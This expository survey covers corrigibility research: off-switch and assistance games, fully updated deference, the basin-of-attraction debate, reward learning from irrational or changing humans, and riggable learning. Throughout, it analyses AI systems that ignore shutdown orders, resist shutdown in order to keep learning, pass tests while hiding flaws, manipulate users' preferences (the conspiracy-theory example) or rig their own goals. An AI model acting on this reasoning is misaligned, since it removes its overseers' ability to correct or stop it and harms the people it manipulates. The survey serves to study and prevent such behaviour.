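### A game of 100 rounds

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds and gives R two possible actions instead of one. In each round, R can take either action, propose one to H, do nothing or switch itself off. If R makes a proposal, H can approve it or tell R to shut down, but she cannot force R to obey. H is rational, and R incurs no penalty for asking her.

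Suppose R proposes the first action and H tells it to shut down. R correctly concludes that the action is bad. In a one-round game, it would have nothing left to gain and would switch itself off. With 99 rounds left, R could still gain if the other action is good, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes that action in the next one.

In the hotel example, Alice might take 100 trips and choose between two hotels, each worth between −40 and 60 to her per trip. If she rejects the first, shutting down is worth 0, while proposing the second is worth an average of 18 per trip, or 1,782 over the remaining 99 trips.

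Freedman and Gleave then give H a third reply, "wait", which tells R to drop the proposal but stay on. This restores deference. If the second hotel is good, a rational Alice says "wait". If she orders a shutdown instead, R can infer that the second hotel is no good either, so it gains nothing by staying on.

This small change matters because it alters what the shutdown order means. With only two replies, Alice has to use the same order for "not this hotel" and "stop altogether". With three, R can infer from the order that it has nothing useful left to do. In both versions R obeys only if it draws that conclusion, so an occasional mistake by Alice is enough to make it ignore the order again. Suppose she says "shut down" in 10% of the cases where she should say "wait". After a shutdown order, R still gives the second hotel a 13% chance of being good. If her later answers are reliable, staying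 on is worth about 387, and R ignores the order. Any chance of a mistake would have the same effect, because proposing the second hotel carries no penalty and Alice can still refuse it.

Freedman and Gleave point out that this R pauses and looks for more information instead of carrying out the action H rejected. They say this might be enough to avoid a catastrophe, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Their game supports this view only because doing nothing is worth exactly 0. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell gives the example of an AI that does harm just by staying on, because it blocks the train tracks while it keeps observing.

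Longer games also make H's task harder. R may propose a plan that runs over many rounds and depends on her answers, and people are more likely to misjudge such a plan than a single action. As a workaround, Freedman and Gleave suggest that H approve only plans in which R asks before every small step. A commenter on their post doubted that small steps are always easy to judge, since nobody could tell whether the individual bits an AI sends over the internet are safe. The workaround also requires R to ask a great many questions.

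### The price of a question

Every question takes up H's time and attention, and R has to wait for the answer. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that, before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate, asks whether it should shut down. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless.

R should ask only if the question costs less than the incentive to defer, Δ. In the hotel example, Δ is 8 in the uncertain case, where the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, and 0.5 in the confident case, where it is worth between −10 and 90. A question that costs 2 is worth asking only if the chance of a bad booking is above 20%. Alice's mistakes lower the highest cost R should accept. If she is wrong 5% of the time, it falls from 8 to 6.7 in the uncertain case.

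Repetition can make the first question far more valuable. If Alice stays at the same hotel on all 100 trips, one answer settles them all, so the first question is worth up to 800 to R in the uncertain case and 50 in the confident one. A second question about the hotel is worth nothing, so R never asks it if asking has any cost. If every trip involves a new hotel and Alice's answers reveal nothing about the next one, each question is worth at most 8 in the uncertain case and 0.5 in the confident one.

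In an assistance game, H and R share the cost of a question, so R skips one only when it expects H to be better off not being asked. In *The Oversight Game*, only H bears the cost. In one version, H can respond to a question only by trusting R or by switching it off for good. If she switches it off with probability q, R loses a fraction q of its expected value from continuing when it asks. So if R has something to gain from continuing, it has a reason not to ask, even if the question costs H very little.

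Repeated rounds can also correct a human who misreads R's silence or its questions. In Tong's warehouse example, the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and would intervene only above 34%. The hazard persists from round to round, and she sees the results. If the stack topples or the robot drops the item, she knows the retrieval was hazardous. Even an apparently normal retrieval, followed by some instability, would raise her estimate to 46%. She would therefore intervene the next time the robot asked, but the first hazardous retrieval would already have happened.

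The burden a question imposes also depends on which other agents are asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who supervises several AI agents and can answer at most one question at a time. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search existing records for it, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task. The model assigns separate penalties to interruptions, answers, searches and delays.

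An agent deciding when to ask a question has to consider more than its own uncertainty. If it has other work to do, it may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. It also cannot rank its questions separately, since each question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a scheduling method that accounts for these delays cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules.

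In the model, an agent searches until another attempt no longer seems worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Alice's emails mention what she wants from a hotel, and each search finds an existing mention half the time. The chance of success is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second if the first fails, and 14% on the third if both fail. Wang and colleagues count a successful search as a gain because it spares the person a question. But the person also loses a chance to object to the task itself. Their agents ask because they cannot finish without an answer, and the model has no harmful actions for the person to stop, so the reduction in questions is weak evidence about safety.

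### Acting without asking

If questions have a cost, R will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave leave open whether this is a failure of corrigibility if R still stops when told to. In the original game, acting at once counts as a failure to defer because it represents disabling the switch. But an R that books a hotel without asking, and cancels if Alice objects, has not disabled the switch.

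Existing definitions mostly concern how R responds to an order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts them to a game of many rounds, in which R must stay off once either side has chosen shutdown. In that game, however, H can reply only when R waits. An R that never waited would satisfy the stay-off condition without ever giving H a chance to choose shutdown.

A more useful test is whether H can still undo the action. If cancelling is free and Alice always notices the booking in time, booking first is worth 18, the same as asking a free question. With a cancellation fee of 5, booking first is worth about 16.1, so asking first is better only if the question costs less than about 1.9. If the booking is non-refundable, booking first is worth 10, and a stop order comes too late to help.

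Acting without asking is therefore acceptable when H can see the action and easily reverse it, and a serious failure when she cannot. But R has to judge which case it is in. In a comment on the post, Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. If R is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, a plea for chocolate will not change its mind, because it may decide the person is reluctant to admit to plain tastes.

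### Fully updated deference

In the 100-round game, R stays on because it can still learn something useful. Arbital makes a more general argument about what happens as R keeps learning. It rests on five premises:

1. R's goal depends on H's values through some fixed rule, and R starts out uncertain what the goal is.
2. R can learn about the goal by observing H.
3. Once R knows the goal, it can pursue it better than H can.
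4. At some point, further evidence is no longer worth collecting. R then averages over the uncertainty that remains and behaves as if its goal were fixed.
5. R can foresee all this.

Suppose R has narrowed its goal down to two candidates, which it considers equally likely. A compromise between them would be worth 50 whichever is right. People left to themselves would achieve 60, and R would achieve 100 if it knew the right one. If R had to choose between the compromise and shutdown, it would let people shut it down. But R can also avoid shutdown, learn which candidate is right and then act on it. It expects this to be worth 100, so it has a reason to resist shutdown.

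None of this is harmful if R ends up with the right goal, so the argument for danger needs a sixth premise, that the fixed rule leads R to a goal that differs from what H values. R then has no reason to heed her objections, because it believes it has already taken them into account. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing the rule, so the error becomes permanent. Carey made a similar point about the robot with the reversed sign, whose beliefs never approach the truth however much it observes.

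According to Arbital, trying to avoid the problem by making R believe that it cannot learn more by watching people would also remove R's reason to defer, because R would then have no reason to think that people's decisions reflect its true goal.

In the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Russell objected that continuing to observe is itself an action. If R isn't certain that people would allow it to keep observing, it should propose doing so and wait for their answer, as in the off-switch game. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that R stops exploring when it expects to learn nothing more, and may still be uncertain then. R can foresee this, so it will protect itself early.

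The 100-round game helps show where Russell and Yudkowsky differ. Russell's objection works if R considers it possible that staying on is bad for H, and if H can tell R so. A shutdown order then means the same as it does in the version with "wait". Yudkowsky has in mind an R whose prior leaves out H's real reason for wanting it off, so no message can convey that reason. Astral Codex Ten reached much the same conclusion, that the dispute depends on whether R could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

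### Is a correct learning procedure enough?

Russell thinks that R could end up certain of a terrible goal only if someone gave it a prior that excluded every good one. A prior that excludes only the exact right goal need not be a disaster. If R's goal is slightly wrong and people get 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without R.

That is true, but it defines the error by the loss it causes. A small error in R's description of human values can still cause a large loss, as when R's model of Alice included everything except her allergy to feathers. Yudkowsky claims that every learning rule anyone can currently state would leave R with a goal whose pursuit destroys what people value. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky calculates how large the loss would be.

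The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the end of deference would be harmless if R's learning procedure were correct. But he answers that many people hoped not to depend on such a procedure, and wanted corrigibility as a fallback in case they could not write down one that eventually finds the right values. Nayebi (2026) likewise presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. An R that is safe to correct only if its learning procedure is right gives people with this aim no fallback. Christiano does allow that uncertainty about values could be useful while R is still far from having learned all it can.

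A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post argued that they had blamed the wrong assumption. In the commenter's view, H's irrationality does little damage if R knows exactly how she errs and its prior includes her real values, and the trouble comes from misspecification, when R is wrong about her errors or her values. The reply agreed that misspecification is a severe problem and doubted that anyone could eliminate it without fully simulating human minds. It favoured learning methods that still work when the model of the human is wrong, for instance by using several such models at once.

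The commenter is right about what causes harm. When R ignored Alice's shutdown order above, its model of her mistakes was correct, and she gained on average. Freedman and Gleave are right that R still disobeyed. An outside observer would see the same disobedience whether R's model was right or wrong.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, argues that errors can shrink over time without a perfect learning procedure. The essay is about an AI system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay informed and to be able to correct the system. If the overseer presses the off button, the system turns off because the overseer wants it to at that moment, and it doesn't have to learn anything from the order first.

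Such a system may be slightly wrong about what the overseer wants, but it needs only a rough idea to predict that the overseer would like those errors fixed, so it will help fix them. When it builds a successor, it will try to give the successor the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version of them. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a broad "basin of attraction", and developers would only have to get the first system close enough to fall within it.

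This is consistent with the argument about fully updated deference, because the two concern different machines. R in an assistance game treats corrections as evidence, and needs no more of them once it can learn nothing more from them. Christiano's system accepts correction because the overseer wants it to, however much the system already knows. Christiano also agrees that an assistance-game R with slightly wrong values could become an adversary.

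The essay's argument relies on the system correctly predicting that people object to being misled or prevented from correcting it. Christiano expects this to become easier as systems grow more capable, but adds that the argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and that some small errors would still push a system out of the basin. A commenter also warned that each change in a long series might look like an improvement on the last, but the series could still end in disaster.

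### Errors that tests do not reveal

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) argues that the process will fix the errors people can see and then stall. Gillen compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. They will soon find the leaks, but to make the ship survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

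The real test of an AI system's aims comes after it has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about what it wants. Developers can usually remove a bad behaviour by training against it, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass their tests. The system may not know what it will want under new conditions either, so its honest help does not solve the problem.

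Suppose a system has 100 flaws, tests can reveal 90 of them, and each round of testing removes half of the remaining visible flaws. After five rounds, about three visible flaws are left, along with the ten hidden ones. Further rounds look successful but remove almost no flaws. Gillen accepts that fixing each flaw helps a little, but thinks this approach will almost certainly fail to produce a corrigible, highly capable AI.

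In the comments, one reader asked why the system couldn't report a problem just as it begins to appear, when the problem is no longer speculative but the system still wants to help. Gillen granted that this could happen, but expected many such changes to be too fast or too messy to catch. The reader pointed out that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, and Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy. Another commenter noted that shipbuilders can test for ten years of rust in about a month by putting damaged joints in warm seawater. Developers may likewise be able to imitate some future conditions, but they have to know which ones matter.

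The same commenter argued that a good Bayesian reasoner never becomes impossible to correct. If people behave in a way that has a one-in-a-billion chance under everything it believes, it should suspect that it has missed a possibility and look for new ones. In the feather example, R thought Alice gave a wrong answer 1% of the time. The chance of five independent refusals in a row would then be one in ten billion, which ought to be a warning.

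But this requires more than conditionalization, which only shifts belief among the possibilities R already considers. R may also never get the warning. Suppose R assigns a 1% prior probability to Alice always denying that she likes good hotels, much like the reluctant lover of vanilla. R then gives any run of refusals at least a 1% probability, however long it is, and becomes convinced that she is in denial.

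*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reprints arguments from MIRI, adds that an AI might immediately work out where its learning will lead and ignore people who say the process has gone wrong. Some commenters on the piece rejected its model of an agent that revises its beliefs but follows a fixed rule for what it wants, noting that people do not behave this way. If future AI systems don't either, the first premise of the argument about fully updated deference fails, though this alone would not make them easy to correct.

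The main positions differ in what they assume about R's errors over time:

| Position | What happens to R's errors | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | They shrink towards zero as R learns | R's prior includes H's true values, or something close enough |
| Arbital | They shrink until R has learned all it can, and the rest become permanent | The learning rule leads to the wrong goal |
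| Christiano | They shrink because R helps people find and fix them | R starts close enough and wants people to be able to correct it |
| Gillen | Visible ones shrink, and hidden ones remain until conditions change | Tests miss important flaws, and R does not report them in time |

Christiano and Gillen disagree mainly about how many serious flaws stay hidden and whether a system would report them as they surfaced. Developers could test both by planting known flaws in a system and changing its conditions, but neither essay reports such a test. Arbital's argument is harder to test this way, because a system that is still learning may defer for reasons that later disappear.

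## Learning rewards from people who are irrational or changeable

All sides in that dispute assume that R can learn about people's values by watching what they do. How much it can learn depends on what it assumes about how people choose, and on whether their values stay the same while it watches.

### From behaviour to values

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, a rule for how a person with given values would act. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the three most common models. One assumes that people always choose the best option, another that they are noisily rational, and the third that they trade some reward for more varied behaviour.

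Suppose Alice passes over a hotel on a busy street for €100 and takes a quiet one for €130. If R assumes she always chooses what is best for her, it infers that quiet is worth at least €30 to her. If R assumes she is noisily rational, it infers only that this is likely. If R assumes she always clicks on the first result, and the quiet hotel was listed first, it learns nothing about her taste for quiet.

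This matters less if R only has to copy Alice, because any reward function that reproduces her choices is enough. But if R has to act for her in new situations, its reward function must capture what she actually values.

### Any values fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what R could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational people are. They describe a person as a pair (p, r), where r is her reward function and p is the planner that turns r into behaviour. They assume R already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help. R's remaining task is to split her behaviour into p and r.

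They prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because some planner always connects the two. Alice's refusal of the hotel, for example, has at least three explanations:

| How Alice chooses | What her refusal then implies |
|---|---|
| She always picks the better option | The hotel is bad for her |
| She always picks the worse option | The hotel is good for her |
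| She refuses whatever she values | Nothing about the hotel |

In the off-switch game, let c be the probability R gives to the second explanation, that Alice is reliably wrong. If the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, R stops asking her once c exceeds about 31%, the same limit as for an Alice who makes occasional errors. Occasional errors average out over many questions, but a reliably wrong Alice's errors don't, because she is wrong every time. If c is one half, R learns nothing from her refusal, and its estimate of the hotel's worth stays at 10.

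Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this does not help:

1. A pair that fits Alice's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it. Its program therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
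2. Some absurd pairs are hardly longer than that. One combines a planner that ignores values with a reward function that is always zero. Another gives Alice a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
3. A realistic pair has to be longer, because it also specifies how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

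The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions. The first two steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

Their other result does not depend on the conjecture. If (p, r) fits Alice's behaviour, so does (−p, −r), in which she wants the opposite and always pursues it in exactly the wrong way. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so even if simplicity ruled out all the other absurd pairs, R would still have almost no reason to prefer the true account of Alice to the negated one.

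### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, but R needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone cannot provide. The weak assumption that Alice is right more often than she is wrong is enough to rule out the mirror image, so her refusal counts against the hotel. The off-switch theorem makes a much stronger assumption of the same kind, that she is always right. Assumptions about how far each bias distorts each choice are harder to find.

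People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone. Designers could try to build these assumptions into R. Asking Alice what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and R still has to assume something about how she answers.

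R might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She would lose only if Bob had four tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The call fits both explanations, but R could distinguish them by seeing whether her reasoning relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. If Alice is human, R would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

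The result is therefore correct, but it leaves room for a practical solution. R needs an assumption about how people choose, however much it observes. Whether that is a serious problem depends on how accurate the assumption has to be.

### Small errors in the behavioural model

Skalse and Abate (2022) found that the noisily rational model tolerates a wrong noise level β. Only the ratio of U_a to β affects how often Alice approves a hotel. Suppose she approves a hotel 62% of the time. If β is 10, the hotel is worth about 5 to her. If R assumes β is 20, it will infer about 10, but it will also double its estimate for every other hotel and so still rank them correctly. R can then choose between hotels, but it can't reliably decide whether asking a question is worth a known cost. By contrast, the model in which people always choose perfectly does not tolerate any error.

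R must also know a person's discount rate, which is how much less they care about rewards that come later. Published estimates of this rate vary widely. The 2022 paper shows that R has to know the exact rate to be sure of learning a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the rate would lead to similar behaviour.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that R cannot rely on this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all possible ways of behaving identically and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If R's discount rate is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed between the reward function it learns and the true one. If the two functions are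 drawn as arrows, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The theorem holds for all three common behavioural models, in any world where actions make a difference.

Suppose Alice values a benefit one year away at 95% of its full value, but R assumes 96%. One hotel requires a deposit worth 9,500 to her and refunds 10,000 a year later. The refund is worth 9,500 to her today, so the deposit leaves her no better or worse off, and she is indifferent between this hotel and another without a deposit. R calculates that the refund is worth 9,600 to her, so it thinks she gains 100 from the deposit. To explain why she does not prefer the first hotel, R infers that she likes the hotel itself 100 less than the other, a difference as large as the whole range of values in the earlier examples.

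The error in this example is 1% of the refund, so a refund of 100 would mislead R by only 1. Errors can become so large because the theorem allows rewards of any size that cancel out over time. Skalse and Abate note that R might avoid the problem by considering a smaller set of reward functions, as long as the set still contains the true one. Their theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that a small error usually causes a large one.

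### Mistakes that reveal more

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if R knows how the person goes wrong.

Suppose R watches Alice decide many times whether to approve each of two hotels, one worth 5 to her and the other 30. If she is rational, she approves both every time, and R learns only that both are good. If she is noisily rational with β = 10, she approves the first 62% of the time and the second 95% of the time, and R can work out both values. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that, for choices between two actions with any number of possible values, a rational person's behaviour may reveal nothing about which value is correct, while a noisily rational person's reveals it completely.

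They then simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control, in small random environments. For seven of them, some degree of irrationality let R learn more than it could from a rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so R learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead gave R about half the information it needed to identify the reward function. This driver revealed a strong preference for speed by leaving the road to overtake.

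Alice's mistakes thus change from an obstacle into a source of information, which is encouraging. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task, much as H taught R better by making one paperclip and one staple. But while H's errors can help R learn, they don't make her a better overseer, since they still lower the value of leaving the decision to her.

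The benefit also depends on how R models the person's errors. When R treated a person with a systematic bias as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she does not see a larger one further away, and R then concludes that she values the two about equally. But R often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it misjudged the strength.

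This result is compatible with the theorem about discount rates, though it looks more encouraging. Chan and colleagues measured average performance, and in the random environments R had only 64 reward functions to choose from, all within a fixed range, which rules out enormous rewards that cancel out over time. An approximate model of human error can therefore be good enough if R already knows roughly what people might value.

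### When preferences can change

So far Alice's values have stayed the same while R tried to learn them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change during the game. Here θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges an event, including preferences, beliefs and moods. R's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. The same event can then have different values, depending on which θ is used to judge it.

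In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them at first, so he values the first one at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. If each round is judged by Bob's values at the time, ten rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

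R could instead judge every round by Bob's initial values, as it might if developers learned a reward function once and then trained R on it. It would then leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob started as a believer, R would show him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

| Whose values count | Bob is not a believer at first | Bob is already a believer |
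|---|---|---|
| Bob's in each round | R converts him | R keeps showing him conspiracy theories |
| Bob's at the start | R leaves him alone | R keeps showing him conspiracy theories |

The two objectives are identical when Bob's preferences are fixed, and R can then raise its score only by giving him more of what he wants. If his preferences can change, R can also raise its score by changing them.

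This also reverses the conclusion of the off-switch theorem. Suppose R judges each round by Bob's values at the time, and asks him at the start whether it may show him conspiracy theories. Bob knows his own values and makes no mistakes, so he refuses, and R gets 0. If R doesn't ask, it gets 800. Its incentive to defer is therefore −800, so the theorem depends critically on preferences being fixed.

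Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that take changing preferences into account. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that R often does best by doing nothing. The same numbers could also describe music lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, which many people would call good teaching, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

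### Learners that steer what they learn

R may also be able to influence what it learns without changing the person. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. In their main example, a child chooses which parent to ask, and that parent's answer determines whether the child will become a banker or a doctor. The child scores 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

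If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can guarantee itself a score of 10 by asking the mother. The child is then choosing its goal, even though it calls this learning. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. They show that an agent with such a process may even take actions that are certain to lower its score under every goal it is considering, to end up with an easier goal.

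They define two conditions that limit this:

- **Unriggable.** Nothing the agent does changes the goal it can expect to end up with, on average.
- **Uninfluenceable.** A fact about the world settles which goal is right, and the agent's actions only affect what evidence it has about that fact.

The second condition implies the first. The second holds if the child knows that the parents agree, because either one would give the same answer. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but fails the second condition. The child expects an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

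A chess example shows why the weaker condition, unriggability, is not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

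Suppose R could ask Alice a leading question about the hotel that makes her more likely to say yes. If R adopts whatever she answers as its goal, and a yes is easier to satisfy, it will ask the leading question. If R instead treats her answer as evidence about a fixed θ, a yes to a leading question is weak evidence, so R gains nothing by asking it. An assistance game therefore meets the stronger condition, provided that θ is fixed and R updates correctly.

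Bob's case violates the first condition because R's own actions change θ. Designers could satisfy the condition by counting only Bob's initial values, but R would then hold him to those values permanently. The two conditions protect the learning process, but they don't determine whether R should serve Bob's initial values or his later ones.

They also do not rule out manipulating the person. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an R that gives a small probability to the idea that a manipulated person really values whatever she wants. Suppose this probability is 1%, and serving Alice as she is would be worth 50. If R could make her so easy to please that serving her would be worth 10,000, manipulating her would have a higher expected value, 100, even if it were worth 0 in the other 99% of cases. This can happen even when the learning process is uninfluenceable, because R needs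 no new evidence to prefer manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument that a robot should sometimes overrule an irrational human.

### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

Until recently, researchers had mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solve one with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. An AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both score 1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one.

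Proximal policy optimisation, a standard training method, largely failed. The shared score depended heavily on the person's moves, and early in training most of the assistant's moves were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for board games. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which moves will score, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's move.

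In 1,000 test games with houses it had not seen in training, the assistant worked with a simulated person:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Person's building moves | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of the standard method | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

In a study with real players, the AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of moves they needed. Players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human, and much more helpful than an assistant that had learned by imitation. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

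These results answer the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve at a realistic size, but they are much weaker evidence about the problems in this section. All 10^400 goals are arrangements of blocks, so a player cannot want something the assistant cannot represent, as Alice did with her feather allergy. The goal stays fixed throughout each game, and nothing the assistant does can change a player's taste in houses. In training, the designers knew the goal and could score every move correctly. The assistant also learned with a fixed model of human behaviour, although the study showed that this model was good enough for real players in this task. Players correct mistakes in a shared project by breaking blocks, and the game has no off switch for the assistant to resist.

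### Guarantees for changing preferences

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game in which H moves first and her preference, θ, can change from round to round.

They prove that H and R can learn to work together so that, over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Any average shortfall below that share shrinks slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if H and R agree on a code in advance.

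The guarantee has three important assumptions. R sees the true reward after each round, so it never has to infer from behaviour alone whether it has served H well. H must follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people would not do. H's preferences may change, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so they cannot respond to R's actions.

An appendix shows that the guarantee depends on the third assumption. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, H has only nine signals, and R scores 1 for guessing the preference and 0 otherwise. The best fixed code would be right at least 90% of the time, because it can leave out the rarest preference. But if the next preference can depend on earlier rounds, an opponent can always pick one that H and R will get right at most half the time. The guarantee fails because it requires them to be right at least 63% of 90% of the time,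 or about 57%.

This proof concerns an opponent who wants H and R to fail, whereas a real assistant would be more likely to push H towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. The reward would then look good, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues score each round by the preference H has in that round. This scoring is harmless when the sequence of preferences is fixed, but if R could influence the sequence, it would reward R for converting Bob.

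## Several humans and several AI systems

Every game so far has one human, whose payoff R maximises. Many AI systems act for several people who want different things, and many now work alongside other AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that H could stand for the whole human race, but this assumes humanity would decide like one rational person.

### One hotel, two guests

A constructed example shows why the off-switch theorem needs a single human. Alice and Bob are travelling together, and R maximises the sum of their payoffs. Booking a hotel is worth 30 to Alice and −50 to Bob, for a total of −20. If R defers to Alice, she approves the booking because it is good for her, although switching off would have given a total of 0. R could give Bob a veto instead, but if the hotel were worth 60 to Alice and −20 to Bob, he would refuse and they would miss a combined gain of 40.

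The problem remains if R doesn't know these values. Suppose it considers the two cases equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Alice approves in both cases, so deferring to her is also worth 10. Bob refuses in both, so deferring to him is worth 0. Someone who cared about the sum would approve only in the second case, so deferring to them would be worth 20. Alice and Bob both judge their own interests perfectly, but R learns nothing about the sum from their answers.

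The formula for Δ still holds if U_a is the sum of the two payoffs. The proof fails at the next step, where a rational H approves exactly when U_a is at least 0. Alice approves when her own payoff is at least 0. For R's purposes, she is therefore like a human who makes mistakes, because she may stop an action with a positive total payoff or allow one with a negative total.

R may still defer to Alice if Bob has little at stake. Suppose the hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, as before, and m to Bob on average, regardless of its value to Alice. Deferring to Alice is worth 18 + 0.6m in total, and booking at once is worth 10 + m. R defers to her if m is between −30 and 20. If m is 30, R books without asking, because each refusal would save Alice 20 on average but deprive Bob of 30.

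### Reasons to mislead the robot

R could instead ask Alice and Bob how much the hotel is worth to them and add up the answers. If the honest answers are 30 and −50, R doesn't book. But if Alice says 60, R books, and she gains 30 while Bob loses 50. Bob has a similar reason to exaggerate how much he dislikes a hotel.

In a one-person assistance game, H wants R to learn her true preferences. Fickinger and colleagues point out that with several people the game is "no longer fully cooperative", because R maximises the total payoff while each person maximises their own. In their main model, each person demonstrates a task, and R then infers a reward function from all the demonstrations. A common method makes R's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations, which is easy to exploit. Suppose Alice books a hotel for €200 and Bob wants R to aim for €150. If Bob books one for €150, R aims for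 €175, but if he books one for €100, R aims for €150.

Fickinger and colleagues found a fast algorithm for computing the best misleading demonstration, so people can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent deception. They tested it with two simulated people in a small grid world. The second person did best by being honest when the two shared some preferences, but did better by misleading the AI system when they shared none.

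### What voting theory implies

When several people teach a shared robot by demonstration, each demonstration works much like a ballot. Fickinger and colleagues show that theorems about voting therefore apply, provided the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people who give them. In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that only two kinds of decision rule give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do: rules that allow only two possible outcomes and rules that let a single person decide. A 1978 extension covers rules that use chance, and permits little more than lotteries over rules like these.

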